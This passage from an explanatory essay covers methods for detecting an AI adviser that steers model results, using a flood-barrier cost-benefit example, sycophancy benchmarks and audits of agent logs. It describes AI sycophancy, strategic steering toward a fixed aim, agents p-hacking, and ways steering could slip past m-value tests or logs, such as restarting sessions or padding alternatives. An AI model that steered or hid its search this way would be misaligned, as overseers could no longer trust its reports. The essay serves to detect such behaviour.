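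An adviser could also register ten configurations and later reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues point out that some registries block near-duplicate entries or make every entry public after a delay. They also argue that waiting for a better model doesn't replace registration, because four of the six models released after their registration could still be hacked by at least one configuration, and a researcher who hadn't committed to a configuration could search for one that worked.

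In the barrier case, the protocol would protect the labels on the newspaper reports but not the discount rate or the equations. It also assumes that the next AI model doesn't share the adviser's aim, which would be false if one company's successive models all favoured barriers. When the researchers looked at one company's models at a time, the protocol still stopped at least half of the hacks, but some of those samples were tiny, and nobody had trained the models to favour an answer.

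### Changing the plan openly

One objection to fixing a model early is that it may be wrong, since people learn about a problem by modelling it. The barrier plan, for example, assumes constant damage, which is doubtful for a growing town. *Comparing dream to reality* similarly argues that strictly following a flawed plan for an experiment is bad statistical judgement.

The town can correct a bad plan without abandoning it by allowing amendments, provided that the adviser dates and explains each one and reports the results before and after it. Suppose the adviser makes two. The first assumes that damage grows by 1.5% a year. The second raises the cost of lifting the houses from $30m to $70m because a survey found weak foundations.

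| Version | Barrier, net benefit | Raising the houses, net benefit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| As registered | $7m | $51m | Raise the houses |
| With growing damage | $50m | $77m | Raise the houses |
| With growing damage and the survey | $50m | $37m | Build the barrier |

The final recommendation is the opposite of the registered one, and both amendments may be right. Growing damage alone didn't change the recommendation. The survey alone wouldn't have led to the barrier either, because raising the houses would still have been $3m ahead, too close to settle the question. The case for building therefore depends on both amendments, and the town can check them by sending its own engineer to look at the foundations and asking a second economist about growth. If the adviser had handed over only the last row, the town wouldn't have known which assumptions to check.

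Rubin (2025) is more sceptical in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, arguing that once researchers may deviate from a plan, preregistration no longer helps readers judge how severely a hypothesis was tested. The table can't show why the adviser commissioned a survey of the houses and not of the barrier site, and an adviser with a target answer could look for problems only in the option it opposed. But the table does show how much each change affected the result, which the town needs to know whatever the adviser's motive.

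Amendments are only useful if readers can find them. Willroth and Atherton (2024) say they have reported their own deviations in separate lists, tables and footnotes, and scattered through the text. They argue that the lack of a standard method makes deviations hard to evaluate. A better method for an executable model is to give each amendment its own switch. With every switch off, the file should reproduce the registered result exactly. If it doesn't, someone has made an undeclared change.

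## Comparing a reported model with the alternatives

A plan stops an adviser from switching models after seeing the answer, but the town still gets one answer from one specification. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen et al. (2016) point out that an arbitrary choice is still arbitrary when it is made in advance. The town can learn more by running other defensible specifications and seeing where the reported answer falls among the results.

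### Extreme bounds

Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, complained that economists fit perhaps thousands of models and report the few they find pleasing. He wanted them to publish the range of answers that a whole set of assumptions allows. In his method, extreme bounds analysis, the researcher divides a regression's explanatory variables into those that belong in every model and those that are doubtful. A model may drop the doubtful variables or combine them in any proportions, and a computer finds the lowest and highest resulting estimates.

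Leamer applied this to the question of whether executions deter murder, using murder rates in 44 US states in 1950. A regression with all the variables implied that each execution prevented 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. He then imagined five researchers who disagreed about which variables were essential.

| Researcher | Variables in every model | Lowest estimate (murders per execution) | Highest estimate |
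|---|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | −22.6 | −0.9 |
| Rational maximiser | Punishment, economic conditions | −15.9 | −10.2 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Probability of execution | −28.7 | +1.9 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic conditions | −25.6 | +12.4 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social conditions | −17.3 | +4.1 |

The right winger and the rational maximiser would find deterrence in every model they were willing to consider. The other three could find either that executions prevent murders or that they cause them. Leamer concluded that the evidence was too fragile to support any claim about deterrence.

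In *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, McAleer and Pagan objected that Leamer's method is arbitrary in exactly the same way as the selective reporting it was meant to replace. Leamer's own results support this objection, since an economist who wanted to show deterrence could publish only the rational maximiser's bounds, and they would look like a thorough check. McAleer and Pagan also showed that the bounds depend only on a standard test of whether the doubtful variables improve the model's fit, so the bounds add no information.

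The low and high values in the earlier table give bounds of 0.51 and 2.06 for the flood barrier. These bounds don't show whether most of the models between them give results near 1 or near 2.

### Multiverses and specification curves

A multiverse analysis runs every combination of reasonable choices and reports all the results. Steegen et al. applied it to two published studies of whether women's religious and political views change with their fertility during the menstrual cycle. In the first study, single women were less religious at fertile times, while women in relationships were more religious. The published p-value was 0.012, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 1% of the time.

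To get this result, the original researchers had to decide which days of the cycle count as fertile, how to predict the next period, who counts as single, and whom to exclude. Steegen et al. listed five such choices and, where possible, took the options for each from the same researchers' other papers. The first study had 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, of which 60 were inconsistent. Of the remaining 120, 7 gave a significant result (6%), about what chance would produce if there were no effect. In the second, larger study, the results of 88 of 210 combinations were significant (42%).

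The full set of results also shows which choices matter most. One answer to the relationship question was "dating or involved with only one partner". In the second study, the result for social attitudes was significant if women who chose it counted as single, but not if they counted as being in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed this choice and cut the two sets to 40 and 70 combinations. Steegen et al. call this deflating the multiverse. They don't set a threshold for robustness, though they suggest the average p-value as a possible summary.

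Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) set out a similar method in *Specification Curve*. The analyst identifies specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant, plots their results in order, and then tests the whole curve jointly. For this test, the analyst can repeatedly shuffle the data so that no real effect remains, recompute the curve each time, and count how often it is as favourable as the original. The published version, *Specification curve analysis* (2020), applied the method to three findings about discrimination against people with distinctively Black names and about hurricanes with female names. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust.

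According to FORRT's glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis*, the method differs from a multiverse analysis mainly in its joint test and its plot. The joint test won't work on the barrier model, which has no dataset to shuffle. The test also measures the evidence for an effect, whereas the town needs to know how unusual its adviser's answer is.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number for this, the m-value. It is the probability that a defensible specification, drawn from a declared distribution, gives an answer at least as extreme as the reported one. If t is the reported answer and T(A) is the answer from a randomly drawn specification A, then

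m = 2 × min{ Pr[T(A) ≤ t], Pr[T(A) ≥ t] }

The formula doubles the smaller of the two tails so that it treats unusually low and unusually high answers alike. Unlike a p-value, which describes how results would vary if the same analysis were run on new data, an m-value describes how they vary across analyses of the same data. If the reported specification were a random draw from the distribution, m would be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so about 5% of honest reports of this kind would have an m below 0.05.

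In the barrier example, the earlier table gave low, base and high values for five parameters, which makes 3⁵ = 243 models. Of these, 127 put the benefit-cost ratio at 1 or more, or 52% if all the models have equal weight.

| Reported ratio | Inputs | Models with a ratio at least as high | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | All at base values | 116 | 0.95 |
| 1.29 | Flood probability of 2.5%, the rest at base values | 51 | 0.42 |
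| 1.72 | Four at high values, with a 40-year life | 7 | 0.06 |
| 2.06 | All at high values | 1 | 0.008 |

With the m-value, the town can easily catch an adviser who sets every input high, but not one who reports 1.29, even though that figure makes a barrier that barely breaks even appear to return $29m more than it costs. An adviser who knew that the town would question any m-value below 0.05 could report as much as 1.72. The model behind that figure might even look cautious, because it assumes the shortest life for the barrier.

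The town has a better chance of detecting steering with a series of reports. A ratio of 1.29 or more would come up in 21% of random draws, but five in a row would come up only about four times in 10,000. An honest adviser who consistently prefers a low discount rate could also produce such a run, so it is a reason to look more closely but not proof of steering.

Equal weights are also a choice. If the town thinks the base values are more likely and gives each base value a weight of one half and each outer value a quarter, the m-value of the 1.72 report falls from 0.06 to 0.025, even though the adviser's model is unchanged.

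### Letting agents find the alternatives

Listing the barrier's alternatives takes a few minutes, but nobody can list every reasonable way to analyse a large survey. Miao and colleagues therefore have AI agents generate them, in a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. An AI writes personas with opposite beliefs about the question and a neutral persona with no stated belief. Several agents then work under each persona, and software logs every specification they try, including those they would never have reported. Other agents repair and review each specification, and only specifications that pass review stay in the set. Finally, Miao and colleagues find where the reported result falls within that set.

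Sixty agent runs produced about 6,000 specifications for testing whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and 4,392 remained after checks and review. The whole set cost about $100, and anyone can reuse it to assess other reports on the same question.

The central 95% of the answers ran from Z = −5.3 to Z = 2.9, where Z is the estimate divided by its standard error. On the scale of the effect itself, this range was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis, so the choice of analysis created much more uncertainty than the limited size of the survey did.

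A range this wide makes the m-value a weak test for steering. An analyst could report a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one, and neither would have an m below 0.05. A report with Z = 2.5 would have a p-value of about 0.01 and would pass the m-value test, although 71% of the specifications gave estimates of the opposite sign. The questions that leave an adviser the most freedom also have the widest ranges, so the m-value is least likely to detect steering on those questions.

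### The human reports

Miao and colleagues compared the agents' set with 897 specifications reported by 42 human teams. Of the human specifications, 13.5% had an m below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws from the set. Only 1.8% had an m below 0.01. The excess was larger among statistically significant results, where 40% of the human specifications had an m below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

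It is also consistent with human teams using a wider range of methods than the agents did. About one in five human specifications used a type of model that the agents never produced. In Alizadeh and colleagues' comparison, human teams also chose much more varied groups of countries. Analysts who choose from a wider range of methods will often get results in the tails of the distribution that a narrower range produces, even if they never discard an unwelcome result. Each team also contributed about 21 specifications on average, and these are unlikely to be independent, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of specifications.

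Researchers could separate these explanations by asking human teams to log everything they try. If a team's reported results were more extreme than its unreported ones, that would be much better evidence of selection.

### How much depends on the agents

When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set with a different agent, OpenAI's Codex, the m-values ranked the human reports in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The two sets placed 93% of the reports on the same side of 0.05. Most reports were never close to that threshold, so this agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. If each set flagged 13.5% of the reports, about a quarter of those flagged by one would not be flagged by the other.

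Bertran and colleagues found larger differences between AI models than Miao and colleagues did. On two of their three questions, models given the same prompt often differed substantially in how frequently they supported the hypothesis, even after an auditor had removed the flawed runs. One likely reason is that Bertran and colleagues gave their agents more freedom, while Miao and colleagues told every agent to vary the same seven kinds of choice, which would push different models towards similar sets.

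The list of seven may also be incomplete. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, warn that a fixed list can miss choices nobody anticipated and so understate the uncertainty. They note that about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from Bertran's runs didn't fit the categories used to classify them.

Human analysts' results seem especially hard to explain with a list of recorded choices. Miao and colleagues used a classifier to predict the direction of an agent's result from its recorded choices. Given one positive and one negative result at random, the classifier ranked the positive one higher 92% of the time. Balaji and colleagues report that in an earlier study of human teams working on the same question, the choices researchers had identified explained only 2.6% of the variation in results. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the agents'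 set of choices leaves out some of what drives human results.

The set also depends on which specifications the reviewers admit. One human analysis in Miao's comparison had Z = −12.2 and an m of 0.03, which means that about 1.5% of the approved specifications were at least as far out on that side. Results that strong should be checked again, because immigration in this study varies only between countries and years, and an analysis that treats 150,000 respondents as independent evidence will greatly overstate its certainty. If the reviewers approved some analyses with this flaw, the tails of the set are too long, and extreme reports look more ordinary than they should. But reviewers who are too strict would make the set too narrow, and sound work would look suspect. In Bertran's experiment, the auditor rejected 18% of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48% of those by Qwen3 Coder, so the screening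 also changed how much each model contributed to the result.

For the barrier, omissions shared by all the agents could matter more. If every agent forgets maintenance, as an honest adviser might, all the models will be too favourable and a report with the same omission will look typical. Asking someone who has run a flood barrier might reveal the omission faster than a thousand more AI runs would.

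### Black holes

The psychologists Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad argue, in Balaji and colleagues' summary, that most multiverses treat the alternatives as interchangeable without justification, and that an uncurated multiverse can become an analytic "black hole". Including a poor option gives it as much weight as a good one, and each additional choice with a poor option shrinks the share of models that avoid every mistake. If three yes-or-no choices each have one wrong option, only one model in eight avoids all three mistakes.

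Including a poor option among the alternatives can also make a steered report look less suspicious. Suppose the town isn't growing, but somebody adds a version of each barrier model in which flood damage rises by 1.5% a year. The set grows from 243 models to 486, and 22 of them now reach 2.06. The m-value of the adviser's most extreme report rises from 0.008 to 0.09, so the report is no longer suspicious by the usual standard. An adviser who supplies both the model and the alternatives could do this on purpose.

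Steegen et al. accept that choosing the options takes judgement, but they think presenting one arbitrary combination is much more misleading. They would include every plausible option unless one is clearly best, in which case they would use only that one. That rule would exclude the growing town if somebody checks whether the town is growing.

Heyman and colleagues offer a more practical reply in *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025). They concede that a researcher can still add or omit specifications selectively, and propose asking independent raters which ones are equivalent. The town could do this by sending the list of options to several flood engineers without telling them how each one affects the ratio. Balaji and colleagues instead build the list from the code of completed analyses and leave people to decide which options are acceptable.

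Choosing the options more carefully helps only to a point, because there is often no good reason to prefer one over another. Short et al. (2026) observe in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong basis in theory. Removing every option without such a basis could leave nothing to compare.

Del Giudice and Gangestad's objection seems to matter more for the m-value than for a plot of the whole set. A reader who thinks an option is wrong can ignore that part of the plot, but can't remove its effect from a single published number. The m-value should therefore come with the full list of specifications and a way to recompute it without the disputed ones. Somebody other than the adviser should also choose the options and their weights, preferably before seeing the reported answer.

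### When the unusual model is right

A low m-value shows that an answer is unusual, not that it is wrong. In Allen and Peterson's hospital experiment, very few of the AI analysts used the right method, so a reference set built from their answers could have made the correct answer look more suspicious than the common mistake.

Leamer also pointed out that when the set of alternatives is fixed, every possible conclusion is known in advance. He thought that great discoveries come from going outside the set for reasons nobody could have predicted. If a new survey shows that the river now floods once every 25 years, the only modeller who has read it will be an outlier until the others read it too.

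That modeller would also report a ratio of 2.06, because a 4% flood probability doubles the original result even with all the other inputs at their base values. The m-value depends only on the answer, so it is the same for this model and the one with five inputs set high. A reviewer can tell them apart because the first model depends on one new survey, which a hydrologist can check, while the second needs a separate justification for each of five favourable choices.

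A reviewer who sees a low m-value should therefore ask why the modeler made the unusual choices, and whether that reason would have been as convincing if the model had given the opposite answer. Nor should a reviewer stop at a high m-value, as the example of the adviser who reports 1.29 shows. Rohrer and colleagues are similarly moderate about multiverses, treating the idea that an analysis could have been done in many ways as a description of ordinary research, including their own, and not as an accusation of misconduct.

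### Deciding when the range is wide

When a result is fragile, Leamer advised suspending the decision or working harder to narrow the assumptions. Steegen et al. also recommend reserving judgement. A scientist can do that, but a town that puts off deciding whether to build a barrier is choosing to go another year without one.

The town also can't treat the 127 models at or above break-even as a 52% chance that the barrier is worth building. That would be correct only if the 243 models were equally likely to be true, and nobody chose the low, base and high values to make them so.

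The set of models can show which uncertainties are worth reducing. The table gives the share of models with a ratio of at least 1 when one input is fixed and the others vary. The favourable value for the discount rate is the low one.

| Input | Unfavourable value | Base value | Favourable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood probability | 17% | 53% | 86% |
| Damage from one flood | 27% | 54% | 75% |
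| Discount rate | 28% | 53% | 75% |
| Share prevented | 43% | 53% | 60% |
| Life of the barrier | 42% | 54% | 60% |

A better estimate of the flood probability would do the most to settle the question, while a study of how long the wall will last would probably change little. Using better evidence to narrow the range of reasonable assumptions is called deflating the multiverse. The discount rate affects the result about as much as the damage from one flood does, but a survey of the river can't determine it. The council should choose the rate openly, since it reflects how much the town cares about its future residents.

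A decision can also be clear when the models' answers vary widely. Raising the houses, the option described earlier, would cost $30m and prevent half of the damage. It beats doing nothing in all 243 models and beats the barrier in 238. The five exceptions all combine the highest flood probability with the lowest discount rate. The town can see that raising the houses is the better choice in almost every case without knowing whether the barrier's true ratio is 0.8 or 1.4.

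All 243 comparisons assume that raising the houses would cost $30m. If it would cost $70m, the barrier does better in 188 of them. An adviser who wanted the barrier could vary every other input honestly and choose this estimate to favor it, so the town should get its own quote from a builder before it pays for another study of the river.

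## Looking for signs of a search in assumptions, code and logs

An adviser who reports a moderately favourable answer can pass a comparison with the alternatives, so the town may also want to look for traces of the search. These can appear in the model's inputs, in how the answer changes when the request changes, in the records of the work, and in the pattern of results across many models.

### A common lean

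Company managers have to estimate amounts that nobody can observe yet, such as the cost of future warranty claims, and they usually know which estimate would make the profit look better. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 540* (2023), the Irish audit regulator's edition of the international standard for auditing these estimates, requires auditors to consider whether managers' judgements suggest bias "even if they are individually reasonable". It warns that bias may be visible only across a group of estimates or over several years. For example, an auditor might work out a reasonable range for each estimate and find that the managers' figures keep falling near the end that makes the profit look better.

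The same idea can be turned into a statistic for the inputs of a model. Someone who hasn't seen the adviser's values makes an independent estimate of each input. Write dᵢ for the distance between the adviser's value and the independent one, in standard deviations, counted as positive if it favours the reported answer and negative if it doesn't. The lean is

L = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / √n

If the adviser is honest and the errors are independent, L has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the earlier example, sixteen shifts of half a standard deviation each moved a model's output by two standard deviations. Those shifts give L = 8/4 = 2.0. An honest adviser would get an L that high only about 2% of the time, although none of the sixteen values would look odd alone.

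That calculation depends heavily on independence. An honest adviser who relies on one pessimistic climate study may get the flood probability, the damage and the storm season all too high. If any two honest errors have a correlation of ρ, the correct formula is

L = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With a correlation of 0.2, the same sixteen shifts give a lean of 8/8 = 1.0, which an honest adviser would reach about 16% of the time. Adding more inputs hardly helps, because at this correlation shifts of half a standard deviation could never produce a lean above 1.12, even with thousands of inputs. Nobody will know the correlation exactly, so the town should try several values before drawing a conclusion.

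The independent estimates have errors too. If they are as uncertain as an honest adviser's, the typical gap between the two sets of estimates is √2 times larger, and even with no correlation the score of 2.0 falls to 1.4. Averaging several independent estimates of each input helps.

The formula gives every input equal weight, but some affect the output much more than others. A reviewer can weight each shift by bᵢ, that input's influence on the output, and divide the sum by √(b₁² + … + bₙ²). For small shifts, the weighted sum is the difference between the adviser's answer and the model's output with the independent inputs. So the reviewer can skip the formula and rerun the model with the independent inputs.

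Both the weighted and unweighted lean are still worth calculating. In an earlier example, one input accounted for half the variance of the output. The adviser expected a reviewer to check that input, so it left it alone and moved fifteen less important inputs by 0.73 standard deviations each. The weighted lean is 2.0, but the unweighted lean is 2.7 because so many inputs moved the same way. An adviser could lower the unweighted lean by moving a few unimportant inputs against its preferred answer, but this would barely change the weighted lean.

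Neither version detects steering through the structure of the model. For example, if the adviser leaves out maintenance but enters every other value honestly, the lean is zero. The test also fails if the independent estimates come from another copy of the same AI with the same preference.

### How far an input must move

A switching value is the value of an input at which the decision would reverse if everything else stayed the same, such as the break-even flood probability of 1.94%. The table gives switching values for the original barrier model and for the version with all five inputs set high.

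| Input | Original value | Switching value | High value | Switching value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly flood probability | 2% | 1.94% | 2.5% | 1.21% |
| Damage from one flood | $300m | $291m | $350m | $170m |
| Share prevented | 80% | 77.6% | 85% | 41% |
| Discount rate | 4% | 4.2% | 3% | 7.3% |
| Life of the barrier | 50 years | 46 years | 60 years | 17 years |

The table is a useful warning about the original model, because a small error in almost any input would reverse the decision. It is falsely reassuring about the high version, as varying one input at a time was earlier. Every switching value lies well outside the range considered before, but smaller errors in two inputs could together reverse the decision. With a flood probability of 1.6% and damage of $250m, both within those ranges, the ratio falls from 2.06 to 0.94.

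Switching values therefore do little to expose an adviser who overshoots the threshold. They are more useful when the adviser stops as soon as the model gives the desired answer, because several inputs will then sit just on the favourable side of their switching values. An honest model of a marginal project will show the same pattern, so a reviewer can use it only to decide which sources to check first.

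Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, and his colleagues proposed a broader review called sensitivity auditing. Ordinary sensitivity analysis takes the model as given and varies its inputs. A sensitivity auditor is also meant to ask who commissioned the model and what they wanted from it, look for unstated assumptions, and check whether anyone has understated or exaggerated the uncertainty to suit a purpose and whether the model answers the right question.

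For the barrier, this would mean asking why the model leaves out maintenance and why it compares the barrier with doing nothing instead of with raising the houses. These questions are useful because they cover structural choices that the lean statistic misses. But the method gives the reviewer a list of things to consider, not a score, and a reviewer who knows nothing about flood barriers may not notice what is missing. It also works less well if an adviser supplies a good excuse for every omission, and an AI can write those excuses as easily as it writes the model.

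### Asking on behalf of opposite mayors

Researchers can compare an AI's answers to users who want different things, as Allen and Peterson did with hospital mergers. The town can do this itself by sending the same request in fresh sessions, half from a mayor who hopes to build the barrier and half from one who hopes to avoid it. The facts are the same in every session, so an honest adviser should give both mayors the same answer, apart from random variation.

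One request from each mayor isn't enough. If the ratio varies between identical requests with a standard deviation of 0.2, two answers to the same request will often differ by 0.28 or more by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.2 between the mayors' average ratios, the town needs about 16 runs for each mayor. To detect a gap of 0.1, it needs about 63 for each. AI-built spreadsheets are cheap enough for the town to afford either.

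Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, offer a way to score such comparisons without knowing the right answer. They took 500 questions from each of three collections: moral disputes on Reddit, pairs of written answers to compare, and contentious yes-or-no questions. To each question they added a short nudge towards or away from one particular answer, with no new facts. The score is

S = log₁₀ [(P₊ + τ) / (P₋ + τ)]

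where P₊ is the share of questions on which the AI gives that answer when nudged towards it, P₋ is the share when nudged away, and τ is a millionth, added to avoid dividing by zero. A score of 0 means the nudge made no difference, and a score of 0.3 means the AI gave the answer twice as often when nudged towards it.

On the moral disputes, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, or roughly 1.3 to 3.3 times as often. Nudges that expressed more certainty generally had larger effects, and those phrased as commands worked most reliably. One of Mistral's scores, on the paired answers, was 5.97. With 500 questions, a score that high is possible only if Mistral never chose the answer when nudged away from it, so its exact size depends on the arbitrary choice of τ. The result is still bad for Mistral, but it doesn't mean that Mistral is almost a million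 times more sycophantic.

The six AI models in this experiment had to answer in a single word, which is very different from building a spreadsheet, but the town can still apply the score to an adviser's recommendations. If the adviser recommends the barrier in 18 of 20 runs for the keen mayor and 6 of 20 for the reluctant one, S is log₁₀(0.9/0.3), or 0.48. The town should also compare the ratios, because an adviser could raise the ratio from 1.1 to 1.8 for the keen mayor without changing its recommendation. It should compare the inputs too, because those that differ between the two groups of runs show where the steering happened.

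A mayor's opinion can also be evidence. If the mayor says "I think the river floods more often than the map suggests", the adviser has some reason to raise the flood probability, since the mayor lives there. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate this reasonable response from sycophancy by adding a third version of the request. They asked AI models for the probability of an outcome with nobody's opinion included, then with the opinion of a third party identified only by a first name, then with the user's own. An AI that is only treating opinions as evidence should respond about equally to the last two. The researchers measured each change in log odds, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p):

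shift due to the user = log odds(user's opinion) − log odds(third party's opinion)

| AI model | Total shift | Third party's opinion | Extra shift for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.55 | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A total shift of 0.40 would move a probability of 50% to about 60%. GPT-4o mini responded to almost anyone's opinion, while Llama responded only to the user's, but a simple paired comparison would make them look similarly sycophantic. The control is imperfect because a user who quotes one person's opinion without an opposing view may seem to share it. Atwell and colleagues expected this to cause some sycophancy too, so the extra shift may understate the total sycophancy. The models are also small, and most are old.

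The same experiment shows why accuracy is a poor test for sycophancy. The researchers calculated what each AI should have concluded from its own stated probabilities. When an AI had reacted too weakly to the evidence, pressure from the user usually moved it closer to that conclusion. Similarly, a mayor who wants a barrier could push an overcautious adviser towards the right flood probability, and the adviser would still be sycophantic.

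A town that finds a gap between the mayors' numbers can try to reduce it. Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling an AI not to be sycophantic helped some models and made others worse. A prompt that took the AI through five steps, including what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite, worked better. For Claude Opus 4.6, this prompt cut the score on the yes-or-no questions from 1.40 to 0.02 when the user sounded certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to go against the user on these questions, and the prompt made it do so more. This isn't an improvement, because the mayor's wishes still affect the number when an adviser contradicts the mayor on principle.

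### Counting attempts and reading the code

If the adviser works in software that logs every run, a reviewer can count how many specifications it tried. If an honestly chosen specification has a 1% chance of producing a particular answer, 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing it at least once. Attempts usually resemble each other, so treating them as independent tends to overstate the effect of the search.

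Careful analysts also run many specifications to check whether a result is robust, so a high count doesn't prove steering. The reported answer's rank among the logged answers is more informative. If the adviser ran 20 specifications and chose one without regard to the answers, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of reporting the highest ratio. The order of events in the log can also be evidence of steering, for example if the adviser stopped after a favourable result or found faults only in unfavourable ones.

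*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents wrote AI research papers. Reviewers read the raw exchanges with the AI model and all the code the agents had committed, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a better story. The agents had begun with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results, though some of the collaborators thought they had settled on those too early. An adviser can also give up too soon on an effect that is really there, so this is another thing to look for in a log.

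Two projects can't show how agents behave in general. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that leading agents refused to select results in one setting and p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another. It concludes that an agent's own caution can't provide a statistical guarantee. It proposes selective replay, a method meant to detect selective reporting by agents and correct the statistics when it occurs.

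The code may also contain choices that the covering note never mentions. ForkSCOPE, the system that Balaji and colleagues built to map the choices in a collection of analyses, looks for these "silent decisions". An AI model sorts every line of a script into passages that make an analytic decision and passages that don't, such as those that load files. It then divides the written report into claims, matches the claims to the decisions, and treats any decision without a matching claim as silent.

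The researchers tried this on 204 AI analyses and 19 human analyses of Bertran and colleagues' question about football referees. The written reports didn't mention about 7% to 9% of the decisions. But someone working from the reports alone would recover only about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% in the human ones. When the human reports did mention a decision, they matched the code less often than the AI reports did.

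The choices that would interest a reviewer looking for a search included switching off all warnings and trying specifications in code that wasn't part of the final script. The way an analyst calculated standard errors had the strongest link with the verdict, but the analysts weren't assigned their methods at random, so this doesn't prove that the method caused the difference. A reader could easily skip a detail as technical as the standard error calculation in a report.

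ForkSCOPE could also help reviewers find omissions, because it groups the choices from many analyses by the question they answer. If most other flood models count maintenance and the adviser's doesn't, the map will show the gap even though there is no line of code to find. The display deliberately hides how each option would change an analysis's result. This encourages reviewers, who may have a preferred answer too, to judge each option on its merits.

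The rate of silent decisions can't yet be measured reliably. It roughly doubled when the researchers used a different AI model to read the same kind of material, and they haven't established which model's reading is more accurate. Processing all 223 analyses cost $804, or about $3.60 each, so cost is not much of an obstacle. But a silent decision is weak evidence of steering, because most reports leave out some details and an adviser who is steering can describe every choice openly and give a respectable reason for it.

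The greater weakness of all these records is that they leave out any work no one recorded. An adviser, or the person using it, could try 20 versions in one account and then produce the best one in a new session, whose log wouldn't show the other attempts. The town can make this harder by requiring the adviser to work only in an environment the town controls. Even that wouldn't stop an adviser that can work out the barrier's ratio without running anything and then write only the chosen inputs into the file. So, unlike a log full of discarded favourable runs, an almost empty log isn't good evidence of honesty.

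### Patterns across many models

A single model gives a reviewer very little data, but a regulator or research group that collects hundreds of models can look at the distribution of their results. Brodeur and colleagues used this approach when they compared results just above and below the threshold for statistical significance.

Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, who devised the specification curve, also devised the p-curve, a test that plots the significant p-values from a group of studies. If the studied effects don't exist and nobody searched for significance, p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 are as common as those between 0 and 0.01. Real effects produce many more of the very small values. Researchers who try analyses until one reaches significance produce too many values close to 0.05.

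This last pattern depends on the search taking enough time or money that people stop as soon as they succeed. An agent that can fit 100 models for less than $2 doesn't have that reason to stop. If it tests a non-existent effect in 100 independent ways and reports the best result, the p-value will typically be about 0.007. A set of such results would mostly have very small p-values and could be mistaken for evidence of real effects. The p-curve is therefore likely to work less well on AI analysts than it did on people.

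Researchers will have plenty of material to test for signs of a search. A post announced in Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* examines 651 papers that AI agents wrote without human guidance, all of which use real data to estimate the effects of programmes. Any statistical test on such a collection has to allow for papers that share data or methods, because 651 papers from one project contain less independent evidence than 651 unrelated ones.

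Results from models without p-values can still bunch at a threshold, such as $50,000 per QALY for a drug or a benefit-cost ratio of 1 for a flood barrier. Suppose 200 flood models from one AI system have ratios between 0.95 and 1.05. If nobody is aiming for 1, about 100 should fall on each side, with a standard deviation of about 7. If 130 are above 1, that is more than four standard deviations above the expected number, which chance is unlikely to explain.

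Steering could explain the pattern, but so could honest practices. Towns may publish only the models that support building, or engineers may trim a design until its benefits cover its cost. Even if steering explains the whole pattern, only about 30 of the 130 models above the threshold were steered there from just below it. A town with one of the 130 would still have a 77% chance that its model wasn't steered. The pattern is evidence about the AI system, but it doesn't show which models the system steered. It also disappears if the system aims well above the threshold, for instance at the 1.29 that passed the m-value test.

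### When the adviser has its own aim

Paired requests can't expose a strategic adviser that favors the barrier, because such an adviser would give both mayors the same inflated ratio. A town that relied on this test alone could trust the strategic adviser more than an honest one whose answers happened to vary.

*The Quiet Bundling*, an essay on AI agents and who controls them, reports that coding agents prioritise their own company's AI models, which may be an example of a fixed preference. It describes experiments on Claude Code and Codex to investigate this. The essay calls such a preference natural, and it need not involve any plan. But if an agent recommends its maker's product to everyone, changing the user's wishes won't reveal the preference, so the tester has to change who benefits. For example, the town could swap the names of two barrier suppliers, leaving the prices and designs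 unchanged, and see whether the adviser still recommends the same name. This works only if somebody guesses what the adviser favours.

Collecting models from many towns is better at exposing a strategic adviser than a sycophantic one. A sycophantic adviser raises the ratio for mayors who want a barrier and lowers it for mayors who don't, so its errors may cancel in the average. A researcher would see a pattern only after sorting the models by what each mayor wanted. A strategic adviser pushes every model the same way, so its errors add up. If the lean in each model is only 0.5, which nobody would question, combining 16 models gives 2.0, provided that honest errors in different towns are independent. Those errors often won't be independent if one AI system is behind all the models, and a persistent lean could be an honest error that the system repeats.

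A strategic adviser could also steer only the few decisions it cares about most. Suppose it adds a lean of 2.0 to one model in 100 and is honest in the rest. The average lean is then 0.02, and a researcher would need about 10,000 models before the combined figure reached 2.0. Examining the most important decisions separately would work better, but the investigator would need to know which ones the adviser considers important.

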